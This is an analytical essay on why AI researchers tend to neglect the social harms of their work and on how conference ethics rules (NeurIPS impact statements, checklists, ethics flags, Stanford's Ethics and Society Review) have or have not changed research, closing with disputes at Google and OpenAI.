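Rewards also explain why papers mention benefits more often than harms. In the sample that Birhane and colleagues read, 32 of the 100 papers mentioned a societal need, but only two mentioned a possible harm. Lack of time cannot explain this gap, because a sentence about a harm takes no longer to write than one about a benefit. A promised benefit, however, can help win a grant or impress a manager. One of the academics noted that researchers usually describe the impact of a proposed project in a positive light. A company researcher's team held formal meetings to list its projects' possible benefits, but discussed harms only when they came up in conversation.

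If researchers neglect consequences only to protect their careers, those with secure jobs should consider them more often. The two full professors in Do and colleagues' study did not routinely consider consequences either. This is some evidence against the explanation, but two people is a very small sample, and professors with permanent posts still have students who need publications.

For more than three decades, the organizers of the Innovative Applications of Artificial Intelligence conference have asked for systems in actual use with measurable benefits. Kou and colleagues report that authors there usually offer more varied evidence for their social claims than authors at the general conferences, who tend to rely on benchmark scores. Researchers who choose this conference may already care more about practical results, but the finding suggests that authors can produce such evidence when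 organizers ask for it.

### Training

In 2019 a group of doctoral students wrote on the Stanford AI Lab blog that nobody had "explicitly instructed or even incentivized" them to speak openly about ethics. They noted that this was already normal, or becoming so, in law, medicine and engineering. A researcher who has never learned to look for social harm may miss it, or may notice it and not know what to do.

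Yet the same post recommends three Stanford courses on AI ethics, policy and safety, and mentions a list of more than 200 technology ethics courses worldwide. Emanuelle Burton, Judy Goldsmith and colleagues had also published case studies in 2017 for lecturers who wanted to include ethics in AI courses. So the students' complaint is better evidence that ethics was optional in their training than that nobody taught it.

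Senior and junior researchers can also each assume that the other has dealt with the problem. Some senior academics told Do and colleagues that students were prepared because they now took ethics courses. Doctoral students relied on their supervisors to spot harmful projects, and one assumed that supervisors knew the dangers from long experience. But a new faculty member felt "incredibly ill-equipped" to do anything useful about consequences.

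There is a little evidence that ethics courses help. One professor described a student who used what they had learned in an ethics class to point out problems the professor had overlooked. This one case doesn't show how often other students do the same. A better test would compare the later research of similar students who did and did not take a course.

Basic misunderstandings seem easy to correct. After Deng and colleagues explained the difference between protecting participants and preventing wider harm, the researcher who had confused the two realised that their whole team had made the same mistake. Applying that knowledge is harder. None of the academics in Do and colleagues' study used the existing tools for thinking through consequences, such as Envisioning Cards, which come from the "values in design" tradition that Crawford and Calo recommended. These tools are mostly made for product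 designers, who know more about the eventual users than a researcher developing a general method does.

A general ethics course is also a limited safeguard. It would not have taught Caruana and colleagues that hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care. Training might have prompted another team to ask why asthma looked protective, but the team would still have needed someone who knew the hospitals to answer.

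### The belief that technical work is neutral

Researchers who believe that algorithms are neutral and only their users can do harm have little reason to study the harm. The anthropologist Diana Forsythe, who observed AI laboratories in the 1980s and 1990s, found that their members tended not to regard social matters as part of the real work. Metcalf and Crawford similarly observe that researchers in statistics and computer science describe themselves as working with systems and mathematics, even when the data come from people.

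The recent evidence for outright neutrality is mostly second-hand. Some academics in Do and colleagues' study knew colleagues who left social issues to policymakers, or who planned to "focus on algorithms and not worry about social issues", but none said they ignored the consequences entirely themselves. Most researchers in O'Donovan and colleagues' survey held the creators of AI systems responsible for the systems' effects.

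A milder belief, more common in the interviews, is that consequences matter but somebody else is better placed to deal with them. Many of the company researchers thought product teams should take charge, because those teams decided what to do with the research. Confidentiality agreements prevented one researcher from knowing whether a product team had adopted their work. Another described losing control once a team took the results.

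This division of labour works only if the product teams deal with the harm, and several researchers said that other teams ignored their warnings. One group published the limitations of a program that writes descriptions of images, then found that the product team, which was trying to meet its quarterly goal, had already put the program into new features. The researcher said that product teams generally did not read such papers.

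Others thought their good intentions made serious harm unlikely. One professor, whose research was meant to reduce an existing problem, told Do and colleagues that it made no sense to worry about its negative effects. But the pneumonia project was also meant to help patients, and a program that acted on the asthma rule could have killed some of them.

Some company researchers trusted regulation. A computational biologist assumed that the government would notice anyone using their work to make biological weapons, and a researcher at a financial technology company relied on its lawyers and security engineers. Both had thought only of deliberate misuse. When Deng and colleagues took them through a draft form for assessing social impact, each identified ways people might misuse the work by accident. Structured questions can therefore weaken this trust in regulation, at least in an interview.

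Kou and colleagues reply to three defences of leaving social questions to others. One is that machine-learning scientists have neither the role nor the training to justify social claims. They answer that scientists can contribute without becoming sociologists, and that outside pressure can improve research. In the 1980s, AIDS activists objected to drug trials that included only very similar patients, and scientists responded by developing trials that better matched ordinary medical practice. This example gives less guidance to someone proving a theorem about neural networks than to someone working on a medical program, which has a clear connection to patients from the start.

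A second defence is that authors could delete any promise of social benefit from their papers. Kou and colleagues think that readers and funders would still assume a benefit, because the field expects its work to be useful. That may be true, but deleting an unsupported promise would at least stop later authors from citing it.

The last defence is that nobody can trace harm back to a general research paper, so the people who apply the research should be the ones to worry about it. Kou and colleagues call this pessimism "intellectual laziness". But the difficulty is real, and their paper does not solve it. Holding someone to account requires a person or body that can ask questions, judge the answers and impose consequences. Patients and defendants have no such power over a researcher whose method ends up in a product years later.

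### Company money

Companies might discourage attention to harm by choosing which projects to fund, promoting loyal staff or making critics afraid to speak. Birhane and colleagues found that 24% of the highly cited papers they sampled from 2008 and 2009 had authors with corporate ties, compared with 55% of those from 2018 and 2019.

These numbers show only that company researchers were present. Showing influence would require evidence that company authors wrote less about harm than university authors on similar topics, or that researchers wrote less about it after joining a company. Too few papers in the sample mentioned harm to allow such a comparison.

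The timing also makes company money an unlikely original cause. About three-quarters of the papers from 2008 and 2009 had no corporate authors, yet at most two papers from those years mentioned harm. Prates and colleagues found no ethics words in the titles of NIPS papers from 2011, a year before the ImageNet result that drew companies into the field.

Choosing highly cited papers probably also makes companies look more dominant, because papers funded by large technology companies tend to attract more citations. In Coakley and colleagues' broader sample, only about 17% of papers from 2013 to 2016 had a company author.

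Deng and colleagues' interviews do contain evidence of corporate influence. One researcher said that earlier layoffs of AI ethics researchers had discouraged people from telling managers about possible harm. Another felt pressure from colleagues to show that their research served the company's mission. All three authors were working at Microsoft Research, one as an intern, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate such problems.

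Working for a company can also make researchers pay more attention to harm. One team had been "doing [their] own thing" while its work was largely theoretical. Once its systems went into products, it began to ask what could go wrong. According to Do and colleagues, academics may have less incentive than companies to investigate consequences, because they do not expect their work to reach many people and are less likely to face a public backlash. Company researchers may, however, have less freedom to discuss the harms they find.

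Governments also influence research. One of the academics had worked on a computer vision project that made it easier for the US National Security Agency to spy on people, and accepted this because it was "kind of why they were funding us". Replacing company grants with government ones would not necessarily make researchers more concerned about the people their work affects.

### Who becomes a researcher

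The AI Now Institute argues in its reports that the people who build AI come from too narrow a group, and so overlook harm to people unlike themselves. Crawford had made much the same argument in her June 2016 essay about AI's "white guy problem".

Two well-known discoveries fit this argument. Latanya Sweeney began her study of online advertising after searching for her own name. After testing leading facial recognition programs on herself, Joy Buolamwini found in 2017 that they performed very poorly for people of colour. The Stanford students cited her work as a reason to make the field more diverse. A white male researcher could have run either test, but would have been less likely to notice the problem.

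One professor told Do and colleagues in an interview that an earlier project by a team without enough diversity had produced something users found "deeply offensive". Another said that a colleague with a disability had taught the team a lot about the people its technology was for. These accounts don't show how often a more diverse team would have avoided a mistake.

O'Donovan and colleagues' survey gives a rough idea of how much the makeup of the field affects its priorities. Bias was the greatest worry of 8% of women and 4% of men, and about four in five respondents were men. If half had been women and the rate for each gender had stayed the same, the overall share would have risen modestly, from a little under 5% to 6%. This calculation covers only gender, and it doesn't show how many problems a more mixed group would notice during a project.

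In Deng and colleagues' study, junior researchers were especially reluctant to discuss harm. A company that hires people from a wider range of backgrounds, but only into junior jobs, may therefore hear little about the problems they see.

The makeup of the field also explains which harms researchers miss better than it explains why they do not look for harm at all. A researcher from any group could foresee that a face-swapping program could produce fake videos, yet the papers on such programs that Birhane and colleagues read did not mention it.

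### Which reasons are strongest, and what they predict

The table ranks the six reasons by how well the evidence supports them as causes of neglect across the field.

| Reason | Support | Would new rules help? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Career rewards | Fairly strong | Yes, if papers, grants or promotions depend on them |
| 2. Gaps in ethics oversight | Strong for the gap, moderate for its effect | Yes, if reviewers can consider harm to society |
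| 3. Belief that technical work is neutral or that others are responsible | Moderate | Partly, by making clear who must act |
| 4. Poor training | Moderate to weak | Only with teaching and practical guidance |
| 5. Company money | Strong for presence, weak as an original cause | Only if the rules also reach decisions inside companies |
| 6. Who the researchers are | Suggestive | Only if people from affected groups have a say |

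Rewards rank first because they explain both what researchers say about their work and what appears in their papers. The gap in oversight is easier to prove, since it is written into the regulations, but it ranks lower because researchers can think about harm without a committee's permission. Company pressure would rank higher if the list covered only company laboratories.

These explanations predict different responses to a new rule. Suppose a conference requires authors to add a paragraph on social impact but accepts the same papers as before. If rewards are the main cause, authors will write the paragraph as quickly as they can and continue the same research. Sixteen of the 25 company researchers said they started thinking about such statements only close to the deadline. If poor training is the main cause, authors will try harder but write vague paragraphs until someone shows them how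 to do better.

A rule should have more effect if it applies before the research begins and controls the funding. Stanford University tried this with its Ethics and Society Review, described in *ESR* (2021). Researchers had to discuss possible harm with a panel before they could receive money from a major AI funding programme at the university. The panel most often raised harm to minority groups, the inclusion of different people in the research plan, possible misuse, and gaps in the data. Afterwards, 58% of the researchers who answered said the process had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again.

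The figures are encouraging, but they come from researchers describing their own work to the university that funded them. They might have changed some of the designs anyway. The review also combined a financial incentive with expert advice, so its results cannot separate the effects of the two. Stanford could separate them by requiring every applicant to identify possible harms, then randomly assigning only half of the applicants to discuss those harms with the panel.

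## What the research community changed, and whether research changed with it

After 2016, AI researchers founded two conferences on the social effects of AI, and in 2020 NeurIPS began requiring all authors to discuss the possible consequences of their research. It is harder to show that these changes affected the research itself, because reviewers can check that a paper has a paragraph about privacy but cannot easily tell whether its authors handled people's data differently.

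### New institutes and conferences

The Partnership on AI, the technology companies' body for developing shared standards, made room for outside critics, as Crawford and Calo had urged, by admitting many non-profits. One of them, the digital-rights group Access Now, resigned in October 2020 because it had not seen the partnership change its member companies' attitudes. The partnership still operates, and one of its more useful products is the AI Incident Database, which it launched in 2020 and another organisation now runs.

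Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker founded the AI Now Institute at New York University to study labour and automation, bias and inclusion, rights and liberties, and "safety and critical infrastructure" (AI Now Institute, 2017). Shortly before its official launch in November 2017, the institute called on public bodies such as courts, hospitals and schools to stop using "black box" systems, whose workings outsiders cannot inspect. Whittaker said there were still no agreed methods for finding out how an algorithm would affect people, the same complaint Crawford and Calo had made a year earlier. The institute has since become independent of the university.

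In October 2017, DeepMind announced a unit called DeepMind Ethics & Society to study the effects of AI with the help of outside advisers. The unit no longer seems to operate under that name, but the company, now Google DeepMind, still employs researchers who work on ethics.

FAccT and AIES first met in February 2018 and still meet today. FAccT, originally called FAT*, grew out of the fairness workshops that began at NIPS in 2014. AAAI and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) started AIES, which covers AI, ethics and society more broadly. Unlike a one-day workshop, both conferences let researchers publish full papers on these subjects and get credit for them. But specialist conferences mainly reach people who already care about their subjects, and researchers who attend only NeurIPS can ignore them.

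In December 2018 Ed Felten, a former White House official, told the audience at NeurIPS that AI experts had spent too long deciding on other people's behalf which technology to release. Axios' *AI makers get political* reported the speech and quoted Brent Hecht, who chaired an ACM association of young computing professionals. Hecht, who had already proposed a way to make the rest of the field consider AI's effects on society, said the number of people deeply concerned about those effects had "grown extensively".

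### The proposal to make reviewers ask about harm

Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues first published the proposal as a blog post in 2018. In the version they archived later, *It's Time to Do Something* (2021), they accuse computing researchers of a "community-wide blind spot". They argue that researchers constantly promised benefits to society but hardly ever mentioned harm, as if doctors wrote only about what a treatment cured and left out its side effects.

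Their remedy relied on peer reviewers, who can reject conference papers. They wanted reviewers to insist that authors consider "all reasonable broader impacts, both positive and negative", and support their claims with evidence. Most papers already described benefits, so in practice authors would mainly have to add a discussion of harms. For example, a grant proposal for robots that care for older people at home would have to discuss the more than one million Americans who did that work. A paper on predicting illness from social media posts would have to address privacy and discrimination, and reviewers would reject it if it didn't.

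Hecht and colleagues thought conferences should still publish papers that would do more harm than good, but that a researcher who kept choosing such projects should find it harder to get a job or promotion, as someone guilty of plagiarism does. They were stricter about grants, because they saw no reason for taxpayers to fund research that would hurt them. The point about promotion directly addresses the problem of career rewards, but universities and companies would have to act on it, since conferences don't decide whom they promote.

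As a starting definition of "reasonable," Hecht and colleagues suggested that authors should address any relevant harm that had received significant press coverage. Reviewers could apply this test easily, but it would catch only the harms that journalists had already noticed. A 2015 paper on courtroom risk scores could have left out racial bias, because ProPublica did not publish its investigation of COMPAS until May 2016.

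They expected authors to object that nobody can predict how people will use a technology. They replied that authors were already making predictions when they promised benefits, which is a good answer to anyone who makes such promises. They added that many harms were easy to foresee. It had been obvious for years, for instance, that driverless vehicles could put drivers out of work.

They also foresaw that some authors would copy the same "boilerplate" text into paper after paper. They discouraged this, but thought even boilerplate would be better than the usual silence about harm.

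### What authors wrote in 2020

NeurIPS adopted a weaker version of the idea. In 2020 it required every paper to include a broader impact statement on the work's possible consequences, good and bad. But the organisers promised not to reject a paper solely because of its statement, and authors who foresaw no particular application could write that the requirement did not apply to them. Reviewers could therefore do little to make authors write good statements.

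For *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact* (2020), Grace Abuhamad and Claudel Rheault surveyed researchers about the new rule. More than 75% of those who had submitted a paper believed the statements played no part in the decision, and almost 90% found it unclear how reviewers would judge the statements. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) reports that, in the same survey, just under half of the authors had spent less than an hour on their statement and the vast majority less than two. One would expect this if career rewards determine how researchers spend their time.

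Ashurst and colleagues collected the statements from all 1,898 papers in the conference proceedings. The statements averaged 169 words. The table gives the results for four of the ten subject areas.

| Subject area | Papers | Authors opted out | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 195 | 25% | 117 |
| Optimization | 125 | 24% | 118 |
| Applications | 283 | 2% | 203 |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 77 | 1% | 211 |
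| All papers | 1,898 | 10% | 169 |

"Opted out" means the authors wrote "not applicable" or something close to it. Ashurst and colleagues made judgement calls on 74 unclear cases. The overall figure would have been 11% if they had counted all of these as opting out, and 7% if they had counted none. Three-quarters of the theorists wrote a statement even though the organisers had made it easy to opt out, so the field was more willing to discuss consequences than the time spent on the statements suggests.

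The authors wrote more readily about benefits than harms. On average, a statement contained 4.6 synonyms of "positive" and 3.6 of "negative". Counting words is a crude measure, as Ashurst and colleagues admit, because an author can describe a benefit to hospitals without using any of the listed words. But Priyanka Nanayakkara, Jessica Hullman and Nicholas Diakopoulos read 300 statements more closely, and their findings support the result. According to Ashurst and colleagues' summary of that study, some researchers left out negative consequences, stated that there were none, or mentioned them only briefly. The most common topics were bias (24% of the statements), reliability (21%) and privacy (19%). Only 6% covered effects on work, although unemployment had been one of the main public worries about AI for years.

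In *Adversarial for Good?*, Albert, Delano and colleagues (2021) read the statements from adversarial machine learning, the subfield that studies how to fool AI systems and how to protect them. Of 88 statements, 58 mostly repeated the paper's conclusions or plans for future work, but 45 mentioned some negative impact. Birhane and colleagues had found that only two of the 100 highly cited papers they read from earlier years mentioned a possible harm. The two samples are quite different, and people who study attacks may be more used to thinking about misuse than most, but the gap is so large that the requirement almost certainly got more authors to write about harm.

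The statements mostly covered familiar topics. In 23 of them, researchers named security as a negative impact, usually the danger that criminals would use a published attack, and in 13 they named some other harm to society. In at least 62, they assumed that making a system harder to fool is always good. That assumption fails for someone who wants to avoid being tracked by a government's facial recognition cameras, because a system that is harder to fool is also harder to escape. Researchers can therefore discuss risks at length without asking who will use the technology on whom, which was Crawford and Calo's main interest.

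Some authors took the task much more seriously. The longest statement, 4,337 words, came with OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, a large language model, and covered misuse, fairness and energy use. The paper named the people who had analysed these issues among its contributors, and it won one of the conference's best paper awards. But good disclosure did not mean caution about release, as OpenAI was already selling access to the model by the time of the conference, with some limits on how customers could use it.

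### Checklists and ethics flags

After one year, NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist that covered social impact along with matters such as reproducibility. The 2021 organisers said authors wanted more guidance and flexibility. Authors could now discuss harm wherever it fitted best in the paper (NeurIPS, 2021). New ethics guidelines also asked them to comment on personal information and bias in their data (NeurIPS, 2021). But the discussion now counted towards the page limit. Authors received one extra page to make up for this, though they could use it for another experiment instead.

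The conference also expanded its use of ethics flags, which reviewers use to request an ethics review of a paper. According to the organisers, quoted by the blog Computational Complexity (2021), only 13 papers received an ethics review in 2020, and the conference rejected four of them "because of ethical considerations". It accepted seven others on condition that the authors made changes, in some cases by removing a problematic dataset. *Examining responsibility and deliberation* (2022) states that NeurIPS could not reject a paper solely on ethical grounds that year, but the organisers are the better source on what they did. The confusion may come from their promise about impact statements, which did not cover objections to the research itself.

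The table compares this with two conferences in 2021. The figures for NAACL, a language processing conference, come from Hakkani-Tur, Zettlemoyer and Rumshisky (2021), in *Takeaways @ NAACL 2021*.

| Conference | Papers sent for ethics review | Accepted on conditions | Rejected on ethical grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2020 | 13 | 7 | 4 |
| NeurIPS 2021 (main programme) | 265 | 8 | 1 |
| NAACL 2021 | about 150 | 7 | 1 (after a conditional acceptance) |

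The rejection rate fell at NeurIPS partly because the organisers sent many more papers to ethics review. In 2020 the ethics experts saw only flagged papers with strong technical reviews, while in 2021 they saw all flagged papers, including those that would have been rejected anyway. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) describes the reviews as "educational, not prohibitive", intended to help authors think about the issues and improve their next version.

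The weak point was the flagging, which was left to ordinary reviewers. Only one reviewer had flagged the paper in 97% of cases where a paper was flagged. The repeat of the NIPS experiment, in which two committees judged the same 882 papers, better shows how arbitrary this was. The first committee flagged 23 papers and the second flagged 22, but both flagged only three of the same papers. Chance alone would have produced an average overlap of about half a paper, so the flags were not random. But kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only about 0.11 on these figures, far below the 0.45 that Birhane and colleagues called moderate for their own readers.

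The ethics experts often disagreed too. When two of them reviewed a flagged paper, neither found an ethical issue in about 35% of cases, and they disagreed in another 26%. Some reviewers had flagged papers simply because they disliked them. Late in the process, the organisers had to run keyword searches to find unflagged papers that used datasets whose creators had withdrawn them for ethical reasons.

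The share of flagged papers fell from 4.37% in 2022 to 3.77% in 2023. NeurIPS (2023) took the trend, and especially a fall among papers presenting new datasets, as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. It could also mean that reviewers had become less willing to flag papers. In the main programme the rate barely moved, from 3.5% to 3.2%. Flags for discrimination and unfairness rose there from 47 to 122, partly because a new form in 2023 required reviewers to name an area of concern. In 2022 they had flagged 80 papers without naming one.

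### The rules in 2026, and the complaint about bureaucracy

NeurIPS still requires the checklist and rejects papers submitted without one before review. The conference's handbook, NeurIPS (2026), tells authors to consider possible harm and lets them discuss it anywhere within the page limit, but does not require a section on broader impacts. The conference's code of ethics covers safety, security, discrimination, surveillance, deception, the environment and human rights. NeurIPS does not accept research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal, and it can reject a paper or withdraw a publication that breaks the code.

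These rules go far beyond those of 2014. But the general guidelines for judging papers, NeurIPS (2026), still list the same four criteria: quality, clarity, significance and originality. Ethical problems can count against a paper, but these criteria give little extra credit for a careful study of whom a system might hurt. A new category for "use-inspired" papers may help. Reviewers of these papers must check that the need is real and comes from people outside the conference. That should encourage researchers to talk to a hospital before designing a program for it, although the guidelines focus more on whether the program meets the hospital's needs than on what it might do to patients.

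Barnett, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers*, call the checklist "long and tedious" and argue that it teaches researchers to see ethics statements as bureaucracy. They also complain that readers of a paper never see the discussion. They compared two music technology conferences. ISMIR offered authors an optional extra page in 2024, and 37 of 133 papers used it, 29 of them to discuss possible ethical problems. NIME requires a statement, and 49 of 50 papers on AI had one, but most of these followed the wording of the instructions and covered little beyond funding and recruitment.

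The NIME statements may simply reflect the instructions, which mention funding, conflicts of interest, consent and animal welfare, but cover the technology's effects only in a vague phrase at the end. If NIME had required statements to name the people who might lose work because of a new music generator, the statements would probably have been different.

The best reply to the complaint is that most papers omit the statement when it is voluntary. At ISMIR, 72% had none, and the researchers with the most to explain may be the least likely to volunteer one. Barnett and colleagues would keep the requirement, but they want conferences to demand a full page, show authors good examples, and collect the statement a week before the paper so that it isn't an afterthought. Hecht and colleagues would add that even a dull statement is better than nothing. That is less certain, because completing a form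 can reassure people who have not thought about the problem, as ethics committee approval did for some of the researchers Deng and colleagues interviewed.

Language-processing conferences have dealt with one part of the complaint by publishing authors' checklist answers. Starting with EMNLP 2025, accepted papers appear with their completed checklists, according to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025). Misleading answers could already get a paper rejected without review. Publishing the checklists lets anyone, not just the three or four reviewers, compare what the authors promised with what they did.

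### Reviewing a project before it has money

Stanford's Ethics and Society Review (ESR) reviews projects before the researchers receive any money, whereas conferences review them when they are nearly finished. According to *Advancing ethics review practices in AI research* (Srikumar, 2022), applicants must identify the risks to society and explain how the project's design will reduce them.

The main argument for this design is timing. *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (2021) argues that conference rules are worthwhile but come too late, after researchers have settled on their data, model and evaluation method. Suppose a team plans to use ten years of a city's arrest records to predict who will miss a court date. At the application stage, a reviewer can suggest that the team interview defendants first and find out how many lacked transport. The project might then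 become a test of free bus tickets. Two years later, when the program is finished, the reviewer can ask only for a paragraph about bias in arrest records.

The ESR also covers everyone who applies for the money, including researchers who would never seek advice on ethics voluntarily. But its reach is small, because a company that pays for its own research does not need Stanford's approval, and neither does a professor with another grant. Early review is also limited because a team can't say much about the errors of a program it has not built. For instance, the dangerous pattern in the pneumonia records appeared only after researchers had trained a model on them.

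### Following papers after an ethics flag

The studies of 2020 and 2021 looked at what authors wrote for a single conference. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, compared successive versions of papers to find out whether an ethics flag changed the research. They used ICLR because it publishes every submission and review, even for rejected papers, whereas NeurIPS and ICML publish rejected papers only if the authors agree.

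The dataset covers 47,893 ICLR submissions from 2021 to 2026 and their 185,194 reviews. It includes 2,498 submissions with a flag, rising from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026. The 2021 data contained no public flags. Of the flagged papers, 1,857 were rejected by ICLR or withdrawn by their authors, who were then free to submit them elsewhere without satisfying the original reviewers.

Authors often change a paper's title or abstract, and sometimes its list of authors, before submitting it again. The team therefore searched a large catalogue of research for similar titles, names and terms, ranked 6,618 candidates, and compared the 601 best matches with the originals by hand. They concluded that 446 of these were later versions of the same project.

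For each pair, they found the ethical concern in the original review, compared the relevant parts of the two versions, and put the result into one of five categories.

| What changed | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant to the concern | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly the wording | 153 | 34% |
| Both procedures and methods | 57 | 13% |
| Mainly procedures | 14 | 3% |
| Mainly methods | 5 | 1% |

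Research counts as changed here if its procedures or methods changed. Procedures include getting consent, restricting access to data and deciding what to release, and methods include the data, the model and the experiments. If a reviewer objects that a dataset of medical conversations contains patients' names, removing the names changes the research, while adding a sentence that admits the privacy concerns changes only the wording. By this standard, the research changed in 76 papers, or 17%. Their authors removed identifying details, tested for safety, obtained consent or approval from an institutional review board, or restricted who could use the data.

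Nishi and colleagues read the complete review histories of 25 cases to learn about motives. They found that authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version. In most cases, only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern, while the others wrote about technical matters. An author who wanted to please the next reviewers would sensibly spend the time on the technical complaints.

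They also invited 25 researchers to an interview, and three agreed. The first described the new version as "mostly similar", with extra tables and measurements, and thought reviews served mainly "to filter out papers". The second accepted some criticisms as fair and recruited 5,000 people to label the data again, but cut the disputed material from the paper and regarded peer review as "an editorial process". The third rewrote the introduction and summary, left the methods and results largely alone, and compared the outcome of peer review to a coin flip. That comparison is reasonable given how often committees disagree. It suggests why authors might wait for new reviewers instead of changing their research, although three volunteers are too few to show how common this is.

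The 17% may understate the flags' effect. Nishi and colleagues could study only projects that reappeared, and they found later versions of just 24% of the 1,857 failed papers. Some authors may have abandoned their projects because of the criticism. If 100 of the missing projects were abandoned for that reason, counting them would raise the share that responded with more than words from 17% to 32%. The study also left out the 641 flagged papers that were neither rejected nor withdrawn, although a conference has the most influence over a paper it is about to publish.

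Some of the flags probably deserved no response. Among flagged papers that two experts reviewed at NeurIPS in 2021, both found no ethical issue in about 35%. If the same was true of the 446 papers at ICLR, only about 290 needed any change. The 76 would be 26% of those, so more than two-thirds of the authors with a real problem would still have left their research unchanged.

The figure could also be too high. Authors may add a safety test because the field has begun to expect one, or because they had already planned to. Nishi and colleagues acknowledge that comparing two versions of a paper shows what changed but not why. A useful comparison would be rejected papers on similar topics that had no flag. If 12% of those also added consent procedures or safety tests, the flags would explain only about five of the 17 percentage points. The coding also depends on judgement. The four researchers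 met regularly to keep their labels consistent, but they do not report how often they agreed.

Even with these doubts, the study is the best evidence on whether conference rules change research, and it suggests that they usually change the text instead. Its main recommendation is to require authors to tell the next conference, in confidence, about any earlier ethics flag and how they responded. An independent ethics reviewer could then check whether the problem remained, without telling the other reviewers. This would remove the advantage of waiting for a new committee. But an unfounded flag would also stay with a paper from one conference to the next, so the rule would work much better if conferences first made flagging more consistent.

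### Disputes inside companies

Conference rules apply only to papers that researchers submit, and companies can stop a paper before that point. In late 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's research team on ethical AI, was preparing a paper with the linguist Emily Bender and others on the dangers of large language models. They argued that these models use a lot of energy, absorb prejudice from their training text, and write so fluently that people think the models understand language. Managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove Google employees' names.

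Gebru asked the company to meet several conditions, including telling her who had reviewed the paper, and offered to agree on a leaving date if it refused. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately, and also objected to an email she had sent to colleagues. Gebru says she had not resigned and that Google fired her. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, said the paper left out recent work on making models more efficient and less biased, and that the authors had given internal reviewers one day instead of the required two weeks. Her supporters replied that the company often approved papers at short notice. Thousands of Google employees and outside researchers signed a letter of protest, and FAccT published the paper in March 2021.

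The OpenAI case concerned future risks. On 9 October 2026 the company announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way communication with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI systems, had been handled, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers wrote that they feared the company's communication about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing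 openly about safety.

Outsiders cannot settle either dispute, because the most important evidence is private. A company may have a good reason to protect confidential information, and it may use confidentiality as a pretext to get rid of a critic. Reading the messages in question and the rules the OpenAI researchers supposedly broke would help tell the two apart.

All four had jobs that involved looking for harm, and both companies had chosen to pay for that work, so neither case is evidence that researchers fail to notice harm. The cases are more relevant to conduct, because they raise the possibility that a company knows about a problem and discourages people from discussing it. They also suggest that such conflicts arise over both present harms and future risks.

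Two disputes six years apart are little evidence of how often this happens. The public hears far more about researchers who refuse to back down than about those who quietly delete a paragraph or whose managers take their advice. A Reuters investigation in December 2020 described something closer to the ordinary case, reporting that Google had introduced an extra review for papers on sensitive topics and that a manager had asked researchers to "strike a positive tone" in one paper. A count of the papers such reviews had altered or stopped, and why, would be much better evidence of neglect than an argument over whether one employee resigned.
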